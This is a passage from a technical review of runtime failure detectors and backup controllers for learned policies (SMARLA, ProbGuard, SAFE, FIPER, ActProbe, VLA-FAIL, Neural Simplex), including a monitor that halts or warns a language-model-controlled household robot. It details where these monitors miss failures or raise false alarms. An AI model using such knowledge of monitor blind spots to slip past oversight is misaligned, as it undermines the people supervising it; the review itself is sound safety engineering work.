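Warnings come much earlier in the other two environments in large part because those environments are so predictable. SMARLA assumes a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, and the standard physics of Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car has no randomness, so the starting state determines whether the episode will end in a crash. In the Mountain-Car example plotted in the paper, the car that crashes sets off in the opposite direction from the safe ones, so an alarm at step 21 may only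 require recognising a bad start. On a highway, other drivers can create or remove a danger at any time.

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the forest with other kinds of classifier but not with other detectors. A useful baseline for Mountain-Car would have been a classifier that reads the state directly, which might do just as well. They argue that Q-values spare the detector from processing complicated states, but Mountain-Car's state is only two numbers, position and velocity, which SMARLA replaces with 13,171 abstract states.

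### Choosing the bucket size

If *d* is too large, very different states fall into the same bucket and the forest loses information, while too small a *d* creates so many abstract states that each appears in too few training episodes. The best range was 0.1 to 0.3 in Cart-Pole, 0.5 to 1,000 in Mountain-Car and 0.06 to 0.6 on the highway. These ranges depend on the reward function, because multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply correct Q-values by ten, and *d* would have to grow with them.

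Values of *d* that gave equally good accuracy on complete episodes could differ in how many steps the detector needed to reach it, especially in Mountain-Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore first found the range with the highest F1-score, then picked the value that gave accurate predictions earliest. They chose 0.11 for Cart-Pole, 5 for Mountain-Car and 0.2 for the highway, where 115,730 observed states were reduced to 136 abstract ones. They also compared alarm rules and thresholds on the same 1,000 test episodes that produced the main results, which probably makes the best settings look slightly better than they are.

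### What the episode description leaves out

The rounding step requires a Q-value for every possible action, so SMARLA works only with a small set of discrete actions. To use it with a policy that outputs a steering angle, developers would first have to divide the range of angles into a small number of discrete choices.

The list of visited states also ignores order, so closing in on a car and then braking can produce the same list as braking and then closing in. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest using the sequence of abstract states in future work, and Kang and colleagues later trained a sequence classifier on crashes found by fuzzers.

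Another problem is that the forest learns from complete episodes but has to make predictions about unfinished ones. In training, a 0 means that the episode never visited a state, while in use it may only mean that the episode hasn't got there yet. Highway crashes also cut episodes short, so a crashed episode has fewer visits than a safe one, and the first few seconds of any drive may resemble it. With visit counts and *d* of 0.9 or more, the estimated risk did start above the alarm threshold and then fall as safe drives went on, so those values of *d* were rejected. Some of the early false alarms at the chosen settings may have the same cause.

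When the policy reaches an abstract state that never appeared in training, SMARLA skips that state. The alternative was to stop the policy, but skipping worked in the tests because such states were rare. In deployment, a run of unfamiliar states is a good reason for concern, and SMARLA would ignore it.

### When the Q-values are wrong

SMARLA doesn't need accurate Q-values as long as their errors are consistent. If a network always overestimates by the same amount, the forest can still learn which values come before a crash. The Mountain-Car results, where SMARLA caught every crash, suggest that it can cope with very large errors. The policy loses one point per step for at most 200 steps, plus up to 200 points for crossing the border, so every possible return lies between about −400 and 0. Dividing any number in that range by 1,000 and rounding up gives 0. With *d* = 1,000, correct Q-values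 would therefore put every state into the same abstract state, and the forest would have nothing to learn from. If *d* = 1,000 was among the best settings, as the paper reports, the network's estimates must have been far outside the possible range.

Errors that appear only after deployment are more dangerous. Suppose the network was never trained on a certain kind of obstacle and greatly overestimates the value of accelerating towards it. The high Q-value makes the policy accelerate and crash, and also keeps SMARLA from raising an alarm.

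Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*, try to get around this by checking whether a value estimate comes true. They train a separate network on expert demonstrations to predict how many more steps a task will take from each state. If it predicts 20 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 18, the robot has fallen eight steps behind, so it withdraws its arm and tries something else. The network usually makes the earlier prediction before the mistake, while the scene still resembles its training data. The full method raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot, although part of the gain comes from how it chooses the next attempt. The check also can't detect a failure until progress has stalled, which may be too late to prevent a car from crashing.

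Even a perfect Q-value measures reward, which isn't the same as safety. The Cart-Pole policy earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, so a low Q-value predicts that the episode will end early. It doesn't show whether the pole will fall, which counts as safe, or the cart will leave the track, which counts as a crash. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) instead trains a separate Q-function for safety, so the approach can also be used with imitation policies that have no Q-values of their own. This function estimates the lowest safety margin on the path ahead, whereas ordinary Q-values estimate a sum. If the margins at the next four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 4, the minimum of −1 shows a violation that the sum of 8 would hide.

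### ProbGuard: estimating the chance of staying safe

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) presents a detector that needs no Q-values. Experts write true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is an abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one abstract state to another and uses the counts to estimate the probability of each transition, which gives a Markov chain. It then calculates the probability that the system will never reach an unsafe state, and raises an alarm if this falls below a threshold θ.

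Suppose a household robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it has a 60% chance of staying away, a 30% chance of returning and ending the danger for good, and a 10% chance of exceeding the time limit. The probability of an eventual violation is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, so the probability of staying safe is 75%. That probability triggers an alarm at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.7.

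ProbGuard works with any kind of policy, but its estimates depend on the experts' statements capturing everything that affects what happens next. Wang and Wei derive a statistical guarantee on the estimates, but even its weaker form requires between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for driving. Their experiments used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

They tested ProbGuard on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. It warned of every violation in advance. They also ran it on safe drives to measure false alarms.

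| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning in any scenario | Median scenario | Longest | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The 38.7-second warning comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe drive, so an alarm at that setting doesn't distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. At θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms, but three of the seven scenarios had less than a second of warning. One had only 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for its calculation. Wang and Wei compare these times favourably with those of an earlier monitor, REDriver, but they give no false positive rate for it, so ProbGuard's advantage may partly come from a setting that raises alarms more readily.

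Some of ProbGuard's false alarms may occur because it estimates the probability that a violation will *ever* happen, and small risks add up over a long drive. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a similar monitor for AI agents, instead calculates the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

In the second experiment, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled a simulated household robot. This time ProbGuard did intervene, either by halting the robot at the first alarm or by adding a warning to the model's prompt. Without ProbGuard, every run ended in either a completed task or unsafe behaviour, so the drops in completed tasks and in unsafe behaviour roughly indicate which runs the alarms affected.

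| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest halting rule prevents 94% of unsafe runs, but it also stops 82% of the runs that would have succeeded. The four halting rows give a ROC-AUC of about 0.63, not far above chance, if their last two columns are treated as recall and false positive rate. Halting therefore improves safety mostly because the robot does less.

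Warning the model gives a much better trade-off at the same threshold. It prevents about two-thirds of the unsafe runs and loses a fifth of the completed tasks. But at θ = 0.9 the alarm goes off in most runs, including most that would have gone well. A fixed safety reminder in every prompt might work equally well, but Wang and Wei did not test one.

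## SAFE and its 2026 successors: failure detectors for general-purpose robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a general-purpose robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", into motions. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations of many tasks. The resulting policy can attempt tasks its training never covered, but it often fails at them. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations in which such policies succeed 80 to 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones.

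Gu and colleagues train one detector, SAFE, on several tasks and test it on others. The MDPFuzz and SMARLA detectors each monitor a policy that does one task. Doing the same for a VLA would require collecting failed runs and training a new detector for every instruction a user might give. A detector that learns only from successful runs and flags everything unfamiliar doesn't suit a VLA either, because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot does it well.

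### How SAFE scores a run

Most VLAs output several actions at a time. The robot carries out some of them, and the policy then plans again from new images. Each time the policy plans, SAFE combines the numbers from the policy's last layer before the action output into a single vector *e*ₜ. A small network then turns this vector into a failure score. SAFE comes in two versions.

SAFE-MLP uses a two-layer network *g*. At each step, a sigmoid function σ squeezes the network's output to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

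*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

The score at step *t* therefore lies between 0 and *t*. Each training run has a single label, *y*, which is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is:

*L* = Σ_runs [ *y* Σₜ (*t* − *s*ₜ) + (1 − *y*) Σₜ *s*ₜ ]

This pushes the score of a failed run towards its maximum and the score of a successful run towards zero. It also favours early recognition, because every later score includes the early outputs. In a run of 100 steps, the first output counts 100 times and the last counts once.

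SAFE-LSTM uses a network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Its score always lies between 0 and 1, and its loss is the binary cross-entropy:

*L* = −Σ_runs Σₜ [ *y* log *s*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*ₜ) ]

In a failed run, a score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to this loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

Both losses treat every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. If a robot carries a pot well for ten seconds and then drops it, those ten seconds become examples of failure. FailureSpot, another detector for robot policies, trains on time-stamped labels instead, but the moment of failure can be hard to choose. Gu and colleagues asked people to mark when each failure happened, using these labels only for evaluation. The annotators had to decide when a robot that keeps missing its grasp has failed, and they marked the point at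 which they would have taken over.

Huang and colleagues tried a cheaper compromise for their detector, ActProbe, by letting the label rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run. For the policy OpenVLA on new tasks, this raised the ROC-AUC halfway through a run from 81.2 to 89.6, but made almost no difference after the first quarter. (These papers multiply the ROC-AUC by 100, so chance is 50.)

### Results on new tasks

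Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in two simulators, LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv, and on a real robot arm. They held out from training three of LIBERO-10's ten long tabletop tasks, one of the four tasks for each of SimplerEnv's two robots, and three of the 13 tasks on the real arm. The table gives the ROC-AUC on the held-out tasks only.

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Simulation average | π0-FAST, real arm |
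|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 58.7 |
| Cosine distance | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| Gripper variation | 64.5 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 70.8 | – |
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 | – |
| Token probability | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 | 48.6 |

The cosine-distance detector compares the policy's current features with stored features from successful and failed runs, much as the MDPFuzz detector compares activations with cluster centres. STAC measures how much the policy changes its plan from one chunk to the next. Gripper variation measures how much the gripper commands differ when the policy plans several times from the same images. Token probability measures the policy's confidence in its own output, and applies only to policies that produce actions as a series of tokens,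 as language models produce text. On the two simulated settings where token probability applies, it averages 61.6, while SAFE-MLP averages 77.0.

SAFE-MLP's lead over cosine distance comes mostly from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO settings, SAFE-MLP averages 75.7 and cosine distance 74.8. These figures are averaged over three random choices of held-out tasks, and SAFE-MLP's results had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across those choices, so a one-point lead means little. STAC does best with π0-FAST, and gripper variation does best with π0. But both need ten plans at every step, which makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond.

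LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last until the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would get a perfect score on complete runs. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run before computing ROC-AUC.

Task difficulty may still inflate the LIBERO results. If the policy fails more often on one new task than another and the ROC-AUC pools them, a detector can score above chance just by recognising the harder task. SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO after a single time step, when the robot had barely moved. The policy's features may already have shown a problem with how it processed the scene, or the detector may have recognised a difficult task. Task difficulty is less likely to explain the results of the other two tests, because SimplerEnv has only one new task per robot and every task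 on the real arm has 30 successes and 30 failures.

On the real arm, SAFE-MLP reached a ROC-AUC of 86.8 on familiar tasks and 64.2 on new ones. If the scores of successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 15% false positive rate would catch about 71% of failures on familiar tasks and 30% on new ones. Gu and colleagues think the failures on the real arm were too varied to share a pattern. In LIBERO, π0-FAST usually fails by making unstable movements that take the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view. These failures probably look similar across tasks.

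### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an alarm threshold using only successful runs. The simple version that Huang and colleagues use starts from the highest score in each of *n* held-out successes. To keep the false positive rate at or below a chosen limit α, the threshold should be the *k*th smallest of these scores, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

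With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, because 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, which rounds up to 46.

This works because a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. Using the 45th score would raise the probability to 6/51, or 11.8%, which is over the limit. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed.

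The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineer might have collected. Any particular set can give a threshold that is too low or too high. For nine out of ten sets, the actual false positive rate will be between about 4% and 17%, and collecting more runs narrows this range.

SAFE needs a threshold that changes over time. SAFE-MLP's running total can only rise, so a fixed threshold low enough to catch early failures would also flag many long successes. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at step *t* to

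δₜ = μₜ + *h*ₜ

where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that step and *h*ₜ is a margin that depends on how much their scores normally vary. To choose the size of the margin, the method finds each calibration run's largest excess over the average, relative to the normal variation, and ranks the runs by it. The limit covers the whole run, so at most a share α of new successes should cross the threshold at any step.

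The guarantee concerns false alarms only. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing nearly all the failures.

It also requires the new runs to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Gu and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, where even successful runs may have higher scores. For example, suppose the highest score in each successful run follows a bell curve, and the curve sits one standard deviation higher on a new task. A threshold set for 10% false alarms would then produce 39%. In their experiments, SAFE's false positive rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of the five benchmarks. Even on familiar tasks, the limit applies to all tasks combined, so one task can have far more false alarms than another.

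Calibrating on successful runs of the new task would restore the guarantee, but the main reason to have a detector for many tasks is to avoid that work. SAFECAST trains and calibrates on contrast sets, which are deliberately altered versions of familiar conditions. This can help with changes similar to those alterations, but the guarantee still doesn't cover a task unlike any of them.

### Three alternatives to SAFE

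Researchers disagree about which signals a detector should use. FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), combines the policy's observations and actions. ActProbe uses the actions but not the images. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines final-layer features with actions.

| Detector | What it reads | Trains on failures? | What changed in the tests | Main result |
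|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Final-layer features | Yes | Tasks | ROC-AUC of 78.0 in simulation and 64.2 on a real arm |
| FIPER | Observation features and actions | No | Objects, targets and starting positions | Balanced accuracy of 78% |
| ActProbe | Actions, instruction and elapsed time | Yes | Tasks | ROC-AUC of 73.8 after a quarter of the run, against 64.8 for SAFE-MLP |
| VLA-FAIL | Final-layer features and actions | No | Perturbed versions of simulated tasks | Area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94 for the policy X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5 |

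These results can't be used to rank the detectors because they use different measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how often the policy fails, since a detector that guesses at random gets a score about equal to the failure rate. VLA-FAIL's two figures therefore don't show that it works better on X-VLA than on π0.5.

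### Detectors that need no failed runs

Failed runs can damage the robot or its surroundings, and no collection of them covers every possible failure. FIPER and VLA-FAIL therefore learn only what normal operation looks like.

FIPER recognises unfamiliar observations using two small networks on top of the policy's image encoder. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. When the robot sees something new, the two networks' outputs differ because the second wasn't trained on observations like it.

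FIPER also has the policy produce many plans from the same observation and measures how scattered they are. It divides the possible positions into cells and computes the entropy, which depends on how many cells the plans occupy. Ten plans split evenly between two cells have an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 3.3 bits if each falls in a different cell. Variance would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different but equally good plans.

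The alarm sounds only when both scores, summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds, so an unfamiliar table doesn't set it off if the policy still has a clear plan. This rule preserves the conformal guarantee, since both scores can't cross their thresholds together more often than either one does.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when *either* of its scores crosses a threshold. The probabilities of a false alarm can then add up to twice the limit, so an engineer who wanted a guarantee would have to halve the limit for each score. Seligmann and colleagues don't claim one. Their first score measures how far the final-layer features *f* are from those in the data used to fine-tune the policy:

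*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

μ is the mean of the training features and Σ is their covariance. The formula gives more weight to changes in directions where the training features vary little. The second score measures how much the policy revises its plan relative to the robot's speed, because the same revision matters more during a slow, precise movement. Computing both scores adds only 1 to 2% to the policy's planning time.

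Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on single-task policies rather than VLAs. They changed the sizes of blocks, moved target boxes, twisted a rope and varied the position of a chair. FIPER's best-scoring version caught 91% of failures but raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs, and its type of threshold has no guarantee. A version with the conformal band had the same balanced accuracy of 78%, but caught 72% of failures and raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs. Its alarms came later, on average after 47% of the time limit rather than 30%.

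Even 16% is well above the limits that Römer and colleagues set, which ranged from 1 to 10%. One likely reason is that the guarantee doesn't cover the altered conditions. The team also calibrated the thresholds on the same runs that trained the novelty network, which probably made those runs look too familiar and the thresholds too low. With only ten successful runs on the two real-robot tasks, the ranking method can't guarantee a false positive rate below one in eleven, or about 9%, unless the detector never raises an alarm.

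The more sensitive version could still be useful for a policy that fails often. If its error rates stay the same, 72% of its alarms would be real for a VLA that fails half the time on a new task, compared with only 22% for a policy that fails in 10% of runs.

### Do actions generalise better than internal features?

ActProbe calculates two numbers from each new plan. One is the size of the commands, because large corrections often come before a failure. The other is the average squared difference between the new plan and the part of the old plan that the robot hasn't carried out. If the policy plans 16 steps and the robot executes eight, ActProbe compares the remaining eight with the first eight of the next plan. A small network with memory combines the two numbers over time.

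After the first quarter of a run, ActProbe and SAFE-MLP perform almost equally well on familiar tasks, with average ROC-AUCs of 77.3 and 76.2. On new tasks, ActProbe scores nine points higher. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that SAFE learns the appearance of its training tasks. A simplified version of STAC also outperforms SAFE-MLP on new tasks, averaging 68.3 against 63.8 in the three settings where it applies. This version needs only one plan per step and no training on failures.

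Results from the other two detectors also provide some support. FIPER's action score alone has a balanced accuracy of 74%, against 67% for its observation score alone. Adding the feature score to the action score made VLA-FAIL less accurate for π0.5 on Seligmann and colleagues' six real-robot tasks. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.83 for the action score, 0.72 for the feature score and 0.77 for the combination. The features do help when a robot smoothly repeats a failed attempt, because its plans may then stay consistent.

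But ActProbe receives the instruction and the elapsed time as well as the actions. When Huang and colleagues tested it on five groups of household tasks, most of its improvement over SAFE came from the instruction. Without the instruction, its average ROC-AUC was 67.3, barely above SAFE-MLP's 65.7. With the correct instruction it rose to 76.8, and with an instruction from a different group it fell to 56.8.

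Elapsed time is a questionable input in LIBERO because failed runs always reach the time limit, while successful runs can end earlier. ActProbe's ROC-AUC is 99.1 on complete runs of new OpenVLA tasks, but a step counter might do just as well. Using only the first quarter reduces this problem, and ActProbe's ROC-AUC drops to 73.0. However, if this means a quarter of each run's own length, failed runs still contribute more steps than successful ones. SAFE-MLP could also benefit from the difference in run length, because its score accumulates over time.

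Gu and colleagues' tests on the real arm also provide evidence against relying on actions. The simplified version of STAC had a ROC-AUC of 38.0 on new tasks, worse than chance. Those runs continued for a fixed time even after the robot had succeeded. A robot with nothing left to do may keep changing its plans, which would make successes look like failures.

### From simulation to a different robot

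Unlike SAFE, ActProbe can transfer from one policy to another without refitting. A version trained on the policy GR00T reached ROC-AUCs of 58 to 70 on π0.5.

Huang and colleagues then applied ActProbe, their simulation-trained detector, to recordings of a real humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton, with 12 trials of each. They counted a detector as correct if it raised an alarm on a failed trial or stayed silent on a successful one. ActProbe was correct in six pear trials and five carton trials, SAFE-MLP in two and three, and the simplified STAC in none and one.

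Although ActProbe did best, its alarms were of little use. In the 12 trials with each of the two objects, it was right no more often than the better of two simple rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one. Its threshold came entirely from simulated runs of a different robot, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply.

ActProbe was more useful in simulated training, where false alarms do little harm. Huang and colleagues used it to end runs that would probably fail and start new ones, retraining the detector as the policy improved. On one task, the policy reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. Part of the reduction came from restarting immediately after each success, which the standard method didn't do.

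Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction, because both its features and its plans may look normal. They suggest adding a vision-language model that checks whether the robot is doing what the user asked. But Römer and colleagues point out that such models are slow and raise an alarm only once the mistake is visible.

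## Neural Simplex: handing control to a backup controller, then retraining

Most of the detectors described so far raised alarms that nothing acted on. The Simplex architecture, an established way to respond, pairs a high-performing controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified backup. A decision module hands control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) used a trained policy as the high-performing controller, retrained it on the actions that the decision module rejected, and then returned control to it.

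### Using an unverified controller safely

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the reasoning behind Simplex in a 2001 article. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates it with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can always get a correct result, and usually a quick one, by running the fast program, checking that its output is in order, and using the slow program if the check fails or the fast one takes too long.

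A single steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex checks only whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 should stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

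The backup doesn't need to do everything the main controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A backup that can only brake is much easier to verify than one that can also navigate to a destination.

### The recoverable region

The decision module must switch to the backup while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. It can't wait until the system is about to break a safety rule. In seminar slides on Sha's article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares waiting that long to braking just before a car hits a wall.

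Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, and let β(*s*) be the backup's action. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states with two properties:

- *R* contains no unsafe state.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The decision module rejects the policy's action *a* if *f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside *R*, so every accepted action leaves the system in *R*. When the module rejects an action, the system is still in *R*, so the backup can take over and keep it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it holds even for a badly trained neural network.

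Phan and colleagues apply this to a simulated rover whose backup starts by braking as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed *v* with maximum deceleration *a* needs a braking distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 m/s², so braking from top speed takes 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m. The rover must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the check adds 0.01 m for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensors. At top speed, a state is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half speed, the braking distance drops to 0.05 m and the required distance to 0.26 m.

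The module's decision depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle 0.42 m away at top speed, covering 0.08 m in each 0.1 s time step. If the policy proposes keeping the same speed, the rover would be 0.34 m away after the next step, which is below the 0.41 m limit for that speed, so the module rejects the action. If the policy proposes full braking, the rover would be 0.348 m away at 0.64 m/s, where the limit is 0.338 m, so the module accepts the action.

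The region is reliable only if the model used to compute it is accurate. If a slippery floor halves the deceleration, braking from top speed takes 0.4 m, and a rover that starts braking at 0.42 m stops 2 cm from the obstacle. Phan and colleagues also assume that the obstacles stand still and that the controllers know the full state. *Learning When to Act* (2026) accounts for the backup's limited strength by triggering the switch below the angle at which the backup would need more force than it can apply.

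### Retraining while the backup drives

In early versions of Simplex, the main controller stayed off after a switch until somebody re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues instead use the time under the backup to retrain the policy. For the rover, this works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the decision module simulates it for one time step.
2. If the action would leave the recoverable region, the backup takes over. The rejected action never reaches the motors, but it becomes a training example with a reward of −20,000.
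3. The backup brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on. Meanwhile, the policy keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates, scores and uses to update the policy once per time step.
4. Control returns to the policy when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

The last distance is the 0.41 m limit plus the 0.4 m that the rover covers in five steps at top speed. A gap between the two distances prevents control from switching rapidly between the two controllers.

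Training the policy to copy the backup would be simpler, but the policy might also copy the backup's weak performance. Training only on safe actions can also fail. In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and using only the replacement as a training example. When tested without the backup, these policies took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Policies trained with a penalty on their own unrecoverable actions took none.

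### The rover experiment

The rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Phan and colleagues first trained the policy for 5 million time steps, then ran the full system from 10,000 random starts. The backup took over in 456 runs and controlled the rover for a total of 70,974 time steps, which produced about 71,000 updates to the policy.

They tested the policy without the backup before, during and after retraining, using the same 1,000 random starts. A test run ended if the policy proposed an unrecoverable action or took 500 steps. As a control, they continued the original training for another 3 million steps.

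| Result in 1,000 runs | Initial policy | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates | 3 million more steps of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 | 78 |
| Time limit reached | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 | 43 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 | 879 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 | −3,320 |

Retraining improved both safety and task performance. The starts came from the whole area rather than only from hard cases, so the rise from 865 to 970 successes is a gain in clean performance. Only 30 runs failed after retraining, so at most 30 of the 865 originally successful starts can have become regression faults. Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the policy was already safer than before retraining, but it ran out of time more often and had a lower average return.

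The comparison with ordinary training suggests that the choice of training examples mattered more than their number. Retraining concentrates on states near the edge of the recoverable region, while the original training starts from random positions. But performance also fluctuated a lot during ordinary training, and after 71,000 extra steps the policy reached the target in only 668 runs. The results appear to come from one training run of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

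Retraining and testing also used the same obstacle layout. A video shows the initial policy coping reasonably well with new layouts, but Phan and colleagues give no success rates for the retrained policy on new layouts. The retrained policy may have learned where these 12 obstacles are.

### The artificial pancreas experiment

The second policy controls an insulin pump for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Too much insulin pushes it below 4, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The backup can only turn the pump off, so a state is recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 if the pump stayed off.

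Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the initial training early so that the policy would perform badly. They then ran the full system 10,000 times. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and never again. In tests without the backup, the initial policy took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs and the retrained policy in none. (The paper puts the number of updates at 61, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers that should each have produced at least one.)

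The average return rose from 824 to 2,402, but much of this increase comes from longer runs. Test runs ended at the first unrecoverable action, so the initial policy's runs averaged 217 steps, while the retrained policy always completed all 500. The return per step rose by about a quarter, from about 3.8 to 4.8. The initial policy was deliberately bad, so this experiment can't show whether retraining would harm a good one.

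### Closed-loop trials on a heavy robot

All these tests measured the retrained policies alone. The performance of the full system, with the switch in place, depends on both controllers and on how often they swap. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, tested such a system on a 6,000 kg mobile robot. A policy trained by reinforcement learning drives the robot towards a goal, and every 50 milliseconds a supervisor selects either the policy or a recovery controller to take control.

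The supervisor notices a bad action only from the state that follows it, so the action has already done some harm. A function that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere measures this harm. A bad action can raise the function's value by at most Δ, called the debt. The recovery controller must lower the value by at least δ, which is larger than Δ, before the policy gets control back. Each recovery therefore starts at a value at least δ − Δ lower than the previous one did. With a starting value of 10, a Δ of 1 and a δ of 1.5, there can be at most about 20 recoveries. Without such a rule, the two controllers could trade control forever without reaching the goal.

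In 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, the recovery controller took over eight times, and each time it met the condition and returned control to the policy. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%. In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached the goal every time with the debt rule and 18 times without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulations compared two versions of the supervisor, so they don't measure how much switching reduces performance compared with running the policy alone. Heydari Shahna and colleagues state that the trials don't verify that the real robot meets the conditions of their mathematical guarantee.

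In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested neural controllers with a backup on a rotating pendulum and a rover. They report that switching to the backup helped prevent faults caused by the learned component. The monitor and backup run in a protected part of the same computer, so the backup can also take over when the neural network is late with a command. The researchers warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

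### What a false alarm costs

The decision module doesn't predict whether the policy will crash. If the rover in the braking example had kept its speed for one more step and then braked fully, it would have stopped 14 cm from the obstacle, breaking the 20 cm rule but not colliding. Phan and colleagues don't report how many of the 456 takeovers prevented a collision.

A needless takeover lowers clean performance because the weaker controller finishes some or all of the run. For false positive rate *F*, the expected loss per safe episode is

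loss = *F* × (*J*_policy − *J*_backup)

where *J*_policy is the average performance if the policy finishes those runs itself, and *J*_backup is the average if the backup takes over at the alarm.

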